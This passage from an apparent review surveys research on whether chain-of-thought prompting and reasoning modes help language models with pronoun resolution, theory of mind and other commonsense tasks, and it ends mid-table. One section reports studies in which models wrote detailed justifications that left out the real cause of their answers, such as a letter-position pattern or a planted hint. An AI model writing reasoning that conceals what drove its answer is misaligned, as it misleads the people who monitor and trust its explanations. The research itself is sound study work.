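A chain can be faithful even if cutting it doesn't change the answer, as Lanham and colleagues point out. The model may have chosen "the son" because heavy things are hard to lift, then given that reason in the chain. The explanation would be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on the written steps.

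### Easy questions and hard ones

A newer experiment supports the idea that models ignore their chains mostly on questions they find easy. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The altered step led Gemma 2 9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school arithmetic, where its ordinary accuracy was 86.5%. The error rate was 22.3% on exam questions from MMLU (ordinary accuracy 74.8%) and 40.9% on the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (ordinary accuracy 57.9%).

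Error rates are hard to compare across the sets, because the arithmetic questions were altered in a different way and the scoring overstated the errors on BIG-Bench Hard. A human check of a random sample from that set found an error rate of 24% instead of 44%. Comparisons within MMLU are more convincing, because all its questions have four options and received the same kinds of alteration. Its error rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

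The BIG-Bench Hard task on recognising sarcasm is fairly close to a standard commonsense test, though none of the sets is one. The altered step misled the model in only 16.2% of cases on this task, the lowest share for any task in that collection. This fits with OpenBookQA, where the model also tended to keep its answer.

The kind of alteration also had some effect. On MMLU, a step that confidently asserted a wrong answer misled Gemma in 31.0% of cases, compared with 8.5% for a step that denied a relevant fact. This resembles the copying that Garcia found, although here the model could still recover before answering. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 recovered more often than Gemma or Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions and on BIG-Bench Hard.

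Jia and Mu note that they measured whether the chain constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the computation inside the model. Because they kept only chains with correct answers, they also can't say how often a model's own mistake leads it to a wrong answer.

### Influences that the chain leaves out

Researchers can also add a cue to the prompt that favors one answer, without editing the chain. If the answer changes and the chain never mentions the cue, the chain has left out part of the cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct option in a prompt always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

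Reasoning-trained models do somewhat better, but their written steps still leave out a lot. In a later experiment described in the same overview, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful, using tests that include OpenBookQA. Among larger models, at least 65% of chains failed the usual hint test on OpenBookQA. But with one kind of hint, up to 72% of the failed chains counted as faithful on a different test, which replaces the chain with meaningless filler to see whether its content affects the answer. With another kind of hint, nearly all of the failed chains failed this test too. A chain can therefore leave out why the model began to favour an answer and still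 contain steps that affect which answer it gives.

Planted hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem without hints. It used 4,834 pairs of questions in which the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no. As with twin sentences, a model that always gives the same answer gets one question in the pair wrong. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors were toward the answer the model favoured on similar questions. Rates for leading models of the time ranged from almost zero to 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, had only two such pairs. The threshold is high, so these rates leave out weaker biases.

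These tests don't all measure the same property. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to do better on one faithfulness test and measured the effect on others, using OpenBookQA. One form of training raised the score by 0.088 on a test that adds mistakes to the chain but by only 0.050 on one that cuts the chain short, and it lowered the score by 0.058 on one that rewords the chain. Training a model to pass one of these tests therefore gives little assurance that it will pass the rest.

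## Models trained to reason before answering

Any language model can be prompted to write a chain of thought, but reasoning models have been trained to write them on many problems, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. Any benefit for resolving pronouns therefore has to carry over from those subjects. The training also makes self-correction more common. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models and ordinary models from seven families on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, and the ordinary ones in 3% to 15%.

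### Six pairs of models on pronouns

In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) tested six models alongside the versions of them that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek had trained the distilled versions on 600,000 samples of reasoning about mathematics, code and logic, plus 200,000 samples of other material such as writing and translation.

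In three of the six English datasets, the model has to say whom a pronoun refers to. The other three test pronoun fidelity and include RUFF, with and without a distractor.

| Dataset | Source of the text | Questions | Change after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Wikipedia | 2,000 | better |
| KnowRef-60K | altered web-forum text | 3,060 | better, and above chance |
| WinoPron | written by researchers | 1,440 | better |
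| MISGENDERED | written by researchers | 3,300 | better overall, worse for Llama 70B |
| RUFF, no distractor | written by researchers | 2,160 | better overall, worse for Llama 70B |
| RUFF, one distractor | written by researchers | 2,160 | better, and above chance |

Gautam took five prompts for each task from earlier studies and adapted some of them. Every question went to all 12 models with each prompt, which produced 847,200 replies. The original models answered directly, while the distilled ones wrote a chain of thought first. A program then searched each final answer for the right name or pronoun and rejected answers that also contained the wrong one.

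With all the models combined, distillation raised accuracy significantly on every dataset, by an average of 31% in relative terms (an increase from 40% to about 52%, for example). Accuracy was still about 20 points lower on average for pronoun fidelity than for coreference resolution, and a distractor still lowered accuracy on RUFF. Where a model could guess between two people or pronouns, most scores ended up only slightly above chance.

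Two people also marked 720 replies by hand, covering ten questions for each dataset and pair of models. They agreed on 86% of them. The original models sometimes answered "her or his", filled the blank with a word that wasn't a pronoun, or never answered the question. After distillation, ambiguous and incomplete answers almost disappeared.

In this sample, 116 answers became correct after distillation, and about 90 of their chains (78%) contained plausible reasoning about who was who. Gautam judged the chains alone, by a generous standard that accepted rules of thumb about sentence structure and stereotypes about names or jobs. In one good chain, the model had to use the unfamiliar pronouns ae/aer/aer for Elijah. It compared them with "he" and "him", then correctly chose "aer" for "Could you lend ___ some money?"

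Another model gave the right answer, but its reasoning was nonsensical. Keith's pronouns were co/co/cos, and the correct word for the blank was "co". The model interpreted "co" as a couple of people and chose it because Keith would probably like to go out with a couple of close friends.

### Could a prompt have done the same?

Gautam concludes that a prompt alone can't elicit step-by-step reasoning about pronouns, but that such reasoning can transfer from training on formal problems. Testing this would require each model's scores with and without a chain of thought, both before and after the training, but Gautam tested the original models only without a chain and the distilled models only with one. The evidence against prompting comes from earlier work, mainly the RUFF experiment, in which step-by-step instructions worsened the performance of FLAN-T5, a model that wasn't among Gautam's six.

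The original models were also at a disadvantage because five of the six were base models, which are trained to continue text but have had no instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). Such a model might correctly identify whom "she" refers to but give its answer in a form that the program doesn't accept. Llama 8B, one of the five, improved by 68% in relative terms, and Gautam attributes part of that gain to learning to follow instructions.

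Llama 70B was the only original model with instruction tuning. It gained less on coreference resolution and got worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without a distractor. A stronger model has less room to improve, which could explain the smaller gain but not the losses. Llama 70B was also the largest model, so this single case can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of size.

Gautam's appendix has a better comparison, using Qwen models that had been instruction-tuned instead of distilled. Instruction tuning improved the base models more than distillation did on pronoun fidelity, but less on coreference resolution. The coreference result is the best evidence in the study that distillation taught the models something beyond following instructions. It doesn't show that the chains were responsible, because the training also included a lot of code, which earlier research had linked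 to better tracking of people and objects in a text. Training the same base models on R1's answers without its chains, as Boizard and colleagues did with a different teacher, would help separate these effects.

Other results contradict the strong form of the conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B had no special training in reasoning, but adding steps to a solved example raised its accuracy on Han and colleagues' hand-written reversed schemas by about 12 points. Prompting can therefore help some ordinary models with some pronoun problems. In Gautam's results, distillation did make weak base models better at answering pronoun questions, partly by teaching them to give an answer at all.

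### From constructed sentences to natural text

Most of the pronoun results so far come from sentences written as tests. In *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada and Cheung (2024) asked whether a system that does well on such sentences also does well on pronouns in ordinary text. They compared Llama 3.1 70B, given 32 solved examples, with Maverick, a specialised system trained on labelled news, conversations and web pages from the OntoNotes corpus. Every question offered two candidate antecedents. The table shows accuracy in percent.

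| Dataset | Kind of text | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | natural | 96 | 87 |
| OntoGUM | natural | 90 | 84 |
| PreCo | natural | 94 | 88 |
| ARRAU | natural | 90 | 87 |
| GAP | natural | 88 | 77 |
| KnowRef-60K | altered natural text | 87 | 73 |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution | constructed | 78 | 82 |
| SuperGLUE version of Winograd | mostly constructed | 73 | 77 |
| Original Winograd questions | constructed | 71 | 82 |
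| WinoGrande, people only | constructed | 60 | 80 |

Llama was better than the other system on all four Winograd-style sets but worse on all the natural-text sets, which test ordinary pronouns. Even so, its own accuracy was higher on natural text, averaging about 85%, compared with 80% on the constructed sets.

Part of Maverick's lead depends on its training data. A version trained on PreCo instead of OntoNotes scored 71% on OntoNotes, far below Llama. But the version trained on OntoNotes also beat Llama on PreCo, so training on the test's own dataset doesn't explain the whole lead.

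Natural text also poses a different kind of problem from a Winograd schema, in which the reader has to work out why somebody yelled at or comforted somebody else. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, Mrs. Long reports that a rich young man has taken Netherfield, and "he" then refers to him several times, once just before the text mentions a Mr. Morris. The reader mainly has to remember who the passage is about. Porada and Cheung added notes to the prompt about gender, number, entity type and the distance between mentions. None of these changed Llama's accuracy on ARRAU by more than 2 points, although stating the correct answer raised it from 86% to 99%.

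The study didn't test the effect of written steps, because Llama chose the more probable candidate without writing any. Still, its results show that a gain on constructed sentences, such as the 2 points from chains on WinoGrande, might not carry over to a news article or a novel. This concern applies less to Gautam's results, because the distilled models also improved on GAP's Wikipedia passages.

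### Switching thinking on and off

Comparing the same model with its reasoning mode (also called thinking mode) on and off avoids differences in training between models. However, turning the mode off doesn't guarantee a direct answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies models that keep thinking after being told not to, including what Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash write before their answers when the mode is off.

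Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested two models with and without thinking mode on 100 everyday questions, each containing a trap. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. The questions fall into 20 categories of five. Another language model marked the replies, and Tang reports no human scores. The prompts didn't forbid explanations, so the models could reason in their replies even without thinking mode.

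| Model | English, off → on | Chinese, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 → 80.3 | 83.3 → 80.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 → 74.0 | 70.7 → 65.7 |

Thinking raised accuracy by about 3 points in English and lowered it by 3 to 5 points in Chinese. None of these differences is reliable, because the standard error with 100 questions would be about 4.5 points if a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong. Repeating the questions helps average out variation between runs but doesn't add questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the published totals of 300 answers per model imply three.

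The effect differed more between categories. Each category has only 15 answers, from five questions run three times, so one answer changes its score by 6.7 points. The table shows how much switching thinking on changed the score in eight of the categories.

| Kind of question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a request or sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Noticing an answer in the question itself | +20.0 | +20.0 |
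| Avoiding a stereotyped assumption | 0.0 | +20.0 |
| Not relying on a broken device | +6.7 | +20.0 |
| Remembering that an object must be present | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Reading the scope of a key word | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Following negations and exceptions | −13.3 | 0.0 |
| Avoiding common mistakes about physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

With thinking, both models gave three to five more correct answers on requests and sarcasm, and on questions that contain their own answer. Thinking did not lower both models' scores by more than one answer on any kind of question. It helped one model and hurt the other on questions about a key word's scope. Tang suggests that long deliberation sometimes leads a model to abandon a correct first answer. That may have happened in individual replies, but the evidence that thinking helps with requests and sarcasm is stronger than the evidence that it hurts performance on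 any particular kind of question.

### Longer chains on complicated situations

The traps in BrainBench depend on one overlooked fact, while the questions in *Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) need several steps, such as working out what an event will eventually lead to or how to prevent a bad outcome. GPT-4o-mini wrote chains of causes and effects, altered them and turned them into 2,500 questions. A harder set of 1,254 questions came from detective stories.

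Every model had to write a chain before answering, so the experiment compares reasoning training with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The "prevention" questions in each set can have several correct options, and a model that chooses any wrong option gets no credit. Because these questions test a model's caution as well as its reasoning, the table also gives averages without them.

| Ordinary → reasoning-trained | Main set | Main, without prevention | Hard set | Hard, without prevention |
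|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Open-O1 | 58.0 → 50.3 | 58.0 → 52.5 | 53.6 → 61.8 | 61.5 → 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1-distilled | 58.0 → 54.7 | 58.0 → 54.2 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 61.5 → 63.9 |
| Qwen2 7B → Marco-o1 | 58.1 → 52.1 | 57.9 → 54.7 | 54.7 → 62.8 | 68.0 → 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → QwQ | 60.7 → 56.7 | 59.7 → 56.0 | 54.8 → 52.0 | 67.0 → 57.1 |

On the main set, all four reasoning-trained models did worse than their ordinary counterparts. Three of them did 8 or 9 points better on the hard set, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning training helps on harder problems. But nearly all of that gain came from the prevention questions. On the other detective questions, only the R1-distilled model improved, by 2 points, while Marco-o1 lost 5 points and QwQ lost 10.

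Xiong and colleagues also found that longer answers weren't always more accurate. When they trained two ordinary models on 8,386 questions made in the same way, accuracy on the main set rose and the answers got shorter. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the models learning which outcomes GPT-4o-mini rates as likely.

The answer key is a weakness of the benchmark. Every model, including GPT-4o, scored between 24% and 34% on one type of question in the main set, which asks for the eventual outcome after an unexpected event. People averaged 92% on the main set, but Xiong and colleagues gave them the diagrams of causes and effects behind the questions. A person without the diagrams might well have good reasons to choose a different outcome.

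### Two verdicts on other people's beliefs

Everyday reasoning often involves keeping track of what someone else knows. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. In its best-known test, Sally puts an object in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. Sally should look in the original place because she falsely believes the object is still there. First-order questions are about what Sally believes, and second-order questions are about what Anne thinks Sally believes.

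*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for reasoning-trained models on three sets of questions about mental states. HiToM contains stories about moved objects, with questions from order zero to order four. Judging by the reported results, it has 240 questions per order, or 1,200 in total. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states in short situations.

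| Ordinary → reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench, worse in every pair on ToMATO, and better in two of five pairs on HiToM. The largest gap was on fourth-order questions, where DeepSeek V3 scored 60.8% and R1 scored 19.6%. Gong and colleagues attribute this gap to thinking too long, because wrong answers on HiToM tended to follow long chains.

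The length limit may have caused many of R1's errors on HiToM. Where a model allowed the setting, output was capped at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and R1's errors clustered at that length. Many of those replies may have reached the cap before giving an answer. This would affect harder questions most, because they need longer chains.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. Gong and colleagues raised Qwen3 8B's HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6% by stopping its thinking after 1,500 tokens and making it answer. When they stopped models that kept writing "wait", R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score rose from 57.1% to 70.1%. Both methods might prevent harmful overthinking, but they would also produce answers in cases where the model would otherwise have run out of space. Counting the replies that contained no answer would help separate the two effects.

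The answer format also affected whether thinking helped. HiToM questions list up to 15 possible locations. When Qwen3 8B had to choose from the list, thinking lowered its score from 55.7% to 48.1%. When it had to name the location itself, thinking raised its score from 51.0% to 62.9%. Gong and colleagues argue that a model given the list tends to look for reasons to pick an option instead of following the story. Working through 15 options also takes up space in the chain.

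Short chains did help on HiToM, where step-by-step prompting raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3 32B's from 52.5% to 64.7% with thinking mode off. These starting scores are a few points lower than in the main comparison.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable verdict using tests from psychology. Claude was the only model that they could run with thinking on and off. Both versions got full marks on the Sally-Anne tests. On questions about a long story with several characters, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

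The clearest difference came from 14 new prompts that altered familiar tests in small ways. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with thinking on and 7 with it off. In one prompt, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it noticed the mistake when the researchers asked why, and earned half a point. Six such half points account for the whole difference between the two versions. De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve but does not give it a new ability.

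Claude failed four of the altered prompts whether thinking was on or off. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view, so he should go to the suitcase. In its chain of thought, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would go to the chest.

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different things. HiToM has long stories, a list of options and up to four levels of belief, all of which lengthen a chain of thought whose length may be capped. De Haan and colleagues mostly used short stories and open questions, marked the explanations by hand and gave credit for corrections. Their much smaller sample, 14 prompts on one model, can't establish a general benefit.

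De Haan and colleagues cite results from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that suggest another reason. The questions come from a reworded set of stories like Sally's. In some stories the character misses the move and has a false belief, and in others they know where the object is. The table shows how OpenAI's o3-mini did at its three levels of reasoning effort.

| Effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
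|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average stayed the same. A model that always assumed the character had missed the move would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones, much like a model that names the same antecedent for both twin sentences. A test made up only of false-belief stories would make the change in o3-mini look like progress. More effort didn't have this effect on o1, whose accuracy rose from 37% to 49% on true beliefs and stayed above 95% on false ones.

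### Neighbouring tasks and newer models

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the newest models in these commonsense comparisons. Tests on related tasks provide more evidence, though some use older models.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) covers 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. It corrected 33 of Claude's wrong answers but introduced 7 new errors. Claude's accuracy rose by 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension, the section closer to coreference.

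In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking made models better at reporting what a described situation contained but worse at working out cause and effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on the first kind of question and rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on the second. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.7% to 1.7% and rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Many commonsense questions also ask what will happen next, so long chains may hurt accuracy on them too.

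Thinking may also affect how a model understands ordinary words. People who hear that some of the guests left usually assume that others stayed, although "some" is literally compatible with "all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) sets out tests of whether a thinking model considers this everyday reading and then rejects it for the literal one. It predicts that thinking will still help models understand hints that depend on the particular conversation.

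*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the newest models covered here, with thinking on and off on tasks that involve individual characters in a text. Qwen did better without thinking when the prompt contained one solved example. Thinking made practically no difference for Gemma on four tasks it could already do almost perfectly.

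## Explanations of why written steps help or hurt

In Sprague and colleagues' tests, written steps raised scores by about 50 points on school word problems and 2 on WinoGrande, but lowered them by about 1 on CommonsenseQA. A good explanation has to account for both the large gain on word problems and the loss on CommonsenseQA.

### Too many operations for one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers, usually several dozen in a large model. Each layer works on all the words at once, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, argue that a chain of thought removes this limit. The model reads what it has written and starts a new pass from there, so $T$ written steps allow roughly $T$ operations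 in a row.

Suppose five people keep swapping coats, two at a time, and the question is who ends up with the red one. Each swap depends on the result of the one before. A model might manage three swaps in a single pass, but for three hundred it would need to write down who has which coat as it goes. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a problem of this kind and on two others that seem to need a long sequence of operations. The models needed many layers or failed altogether without a chain of written steps, but with one they succeeded once they had more than a few layers. By contrast, one layer was enough for the simplest form of modular addition, which a computer can do in parallel.

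The formal results describe what a transformer could solve at every input length if its weights were ideal. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved the results in the last two rows of this table in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, using an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture.

| Steps written for an input of $n$ words | What the transformer can solve |
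|---|---|
| None | only problems within reach of circuits with a fixed number of layers |
| About $\log n$ | little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | anything a finite-state machine can do, including the coat problem |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claim that written steps add computational power depends on the widely held but unproved belief that fixed-depth circuits can't solve all these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

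A Winograd schema doesn't seem to need many operations in a row. For the lifting sentence, the model has to identify who is lifting whom, recall what makes a lift fail, and match that with "weak" or "heavy". It can do the first two at the same time. The formal results don't settle this question, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and the lifting sentence has 11 words. Still, a few operations should fit into several dozen layers, whereas the average chain on WinoGrande was about 80 words long.

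This explanation predicts almost no gain on WinoGrande or CommonsenseQA, some gain on questions that combine facts, and the largest gain on arithmetic. The results mostly agree, with StrategyQA gaining more than the other commonsense sets. But Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of short-answer questions that each combine several facts. Perhaps a model can still combine a few linked facts in one pass.

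Limited capacity can't explain why chains sometimes lower accuracy. The proofs also show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey these results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and call relating them to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

Longer texts could be different. If a story described three hundred swaps and then mentioned that "the owner of the red coat" had lost "her" keys, finding the antecedent would require tracking the whole sequence. RUFF's distractors don't create this difficulty, because the accountant's pronoun never changes.

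### Planning an answer and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by separating planning from execution. In one of their word problems, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution is doing the division, which gives 40.

Researchers had models write plans as Python programs for arithmetic and as logical formulas for logic puzzles. They then compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan: the model answered directly, the model worked through the plan in writing, or a separate program ran it. For many models and question sets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain over direct prompting. Working through the plan in writing accounted for more, though in most settings running it with the separate program gave better results.

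Their results on MMLU's exam questions show a similar pattern. As much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

A Winograd schema has almost no steps to carry out. Once the model recalls, for example, that a lifter needs strength, it has the answer. Similarly, when a CommonsenseQA question asks where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day, the model has to think of a waterfall, without needing to calculate anything. StrategyQA questions do have several steps, but Sprague and colleagues argue that each is easy to carry out, which would explain the modest gain from writing them out.

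The planning experiment covered only mathematics and logic, so applying its results to everyday knowledge is an extrapolation. That extrapolation fits the small effects on commonsense questions well, but like the capacity explanation, it would explain why chains don't help, not why they hurt.

### Errors that add up

Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a chain has $k$ steps, each right with probability $p$, and that errors are independent and the model never repairs them. The whole chain is then right with probability $p^k$. For five steps,

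$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

GPT-4o scored 86.5% on WinoGrande with direct prompting. A five-step chain would score about half a point lower if each step were 97% reliable and about 4 points higher if each were 98% reliable. To match direct prompting, each step would need to be 97.1% reliable in a five-step chain, 95.3% in a three-step chain, and 98.6% in a ten-step chain.

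This sensitivity could explain why some models gain while similar ones lose on the same questions. It also makes the explanation hard to test, because some value of $p$ would fit almost any score and nobody has measured $p$ for pronoun questions. GPT-4o's score of 89.7% with a chain, for example, corresponds to five steps at 97.8% each. The steps are also hard to count, because a chain may contain a false remark that the conclusion doesn't use, and $k$ should include only the steps on which the answer depends.

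Models also recover from mistakes, or get the right answer by luck. Let $a$ be the share of faulty chains that end in a right answer anyway, and $f$ the share of sound chains that do. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = f\,p^k + a\,(1-p^k)$$

The simple version assumes $f=1$ and $a=0$. But on a question with two options, a model that makes a mistake in its steps and then guesses will be right half the time, so $a$ could easily be 0.5. The table shows what happens with five steps.

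| Assumption | $p = 0.97$ | $p = 0.98$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every faulty chain ends in a wrong answer | 85.9% | 90.4% |
| Half of the faulty chains end in a right answer | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| The same, but a tenth of the sound chains end in a wrong answer | 84.3% | 86.2% |

When correct answers reached by luck from flawed chains are counted, chain-of-thought prompting beats direct prompting at both levels of reliability, and the per-step accuracy needed to match direct prompting drops to 93.9%. The advantage disappears if the model also fails to follow a tenth of its sound chains. Such failures are plausible, because GPT-3.5 sometimes explained a WinoBias sentence correctly and then named the wrong person.

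The value of $a$ probably varies a lot. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma still reached the right answer after 59% to 96% of altered steps, depending on the question set, though it had originally answered all of these questions correctly. Deliberate checking may not be the main reason it recovered. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that when reasoning models reflect on their work, they mostly confirm what they have and rarely change the final answer. It also describes models that gave correct answers after invalid or irrelevant chains. But luck won't help if the faulty step points firmly at one candidate, as when a chain starts from the idea that seniors are weak and so will usually end with the senior.

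Errors aren't independent either. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied puzzles that require exact tracking of a changing arrangement. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% on puzzles that needed 10 moves to 34% on those that needed 30. They propose that the error rate rises with each step, by 0.1 percentage points in their illustrative figures for GPT-4o. By their formula, this rise lowers the chance of a flawless chain by about 37% over 30 steps but only about 1.5% over five, so it would hardly matter for a short chain about a pronoun.

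They also found that one error made the next more likely. This clustering can favour chains, because if the average number of errors stays the same but they fall in fewer chains, more chains have no errors.

### The best length for a chain

The calculation with $p^k$ treats the reliability of a step as fixed, but dividing a problem more finely should make each step easier. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, built a model of this trade-off. Let $x$ be the chance of a wrong answer if the model tries to do all the work in one step. In their simplest case, dividing the work into $N$ steps reduces the error in each to $x/N$. At every step, however, the model also has a chance $\sigma$ of asking itself the wrong sub-question. Leaving out a constant factor, accuracy is

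$$A(N)=\left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right)\right]^N$$

If $x$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.02, accuracy rises from 49% with one step to 54% with three, then falls back to 49% with ten. The best number of steps is higher for harder problems and lower for more capable models.

If a model answers a pronoun question correctly 86.5% of the time in one step, the formula predicts that adding steps could raise accuracy to at most 87.4%, even if the model never asked the wrong sub-question. GPT-4o's actual score with a chain is higher than this ceiling. If the model asked the wrong sub-question 1% of the time, two steps would be slightly worse than one. The ceiling depends on the assumption that error shrinks in proportion to the number of steps, and Wu and colleagues also consider other relationships. They didn't apply the formula to pronouns.

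Their measurements come mostly from mathematics. On 30 hard competition problems, with 60 solutions to each, the best average length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. Picking the best length after seeing the scores makes it look better than it is, especially with so few problems, but other studies found similar patterns:

- *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that accuracy on a given question rises with the length of the reply, then falls.
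- *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains for the same mathematics question. The shortest was right more often than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average.
- *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also found that the best length grows with difficulty and shrinks with capability. It attributes the second result to overfitting, meaning that larger models learn the details of their training examples too closely, and not to errors adding up along the chain.

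A long chain may result from a model's difficulty with a question as well as cause errors. A model that has made a mistake or can't find an answer often keeps writing, so the shortest of several chains would tend to be right even if length did no harm. On WinoGrande, models that wrote longer chains had larger gains, but a comparison between models can't show the best length for any one of them.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) presents a theory in which the error in choosing among $m$ answers grows in proportion to $m^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the inputs. A chain of thought replaces one choice among many answers with several choices among a few. If $d$ is 2, the error is proportional to $m$, so choosing directly among 100 answers gives an error of 100 units, while two successive choices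 among 10 give 10 + 10 = 20.

A choice between two answers can't be divided any further, so splitting it over two steps raises the error from 2 units to $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8. More generally, the theory predicts that lengthening a chain hurts if each step offers fewer than $e^{d/2}$ options, which is about 2.7 when $d$ is 2 and 7.4 when $d$ is 4.

The commonsense results don't support the inference that, under this theory, a long chain is a poor choice for a pronoun question with two candidates. On average, chains improved results on WinoGrande and StrategyQA, which each have two possible answers, and worsened them on CommonsenseQA, which has five. Nadgir and colleagues tested artificial tasks and mathematics, not commonsense questions. The number of printed options may also be the wrong thing to count, because a yes-or-no question from StrategyQA can depend on a date or a person that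 the model has to pick from many. Finally, the theory compares upper limits on the error, and the actual errors could rank differently.

### Judgements that people make better without words

People sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which psychologists had found this effect and gave versions of them to models. Chains caused large losses on three:

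- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and decides whether a new string follows them too. Guessing would score 50%.
- **Faces.** The model sees a face, then picks out the same person from five images of people who all fit the same description. Guessing would score 20%.
- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learns which of two classes each of ten vehicles belongs to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicts the class for 80% of vehicles, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly. The score is the number of passes through the list before the model gets them all right, up to a limit of 15.

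The table lists the result with direct prompting first. The first two columns show accuracy in percent, and the last shows the number of passes (lower is better).

| Model | Grammar | Faces | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
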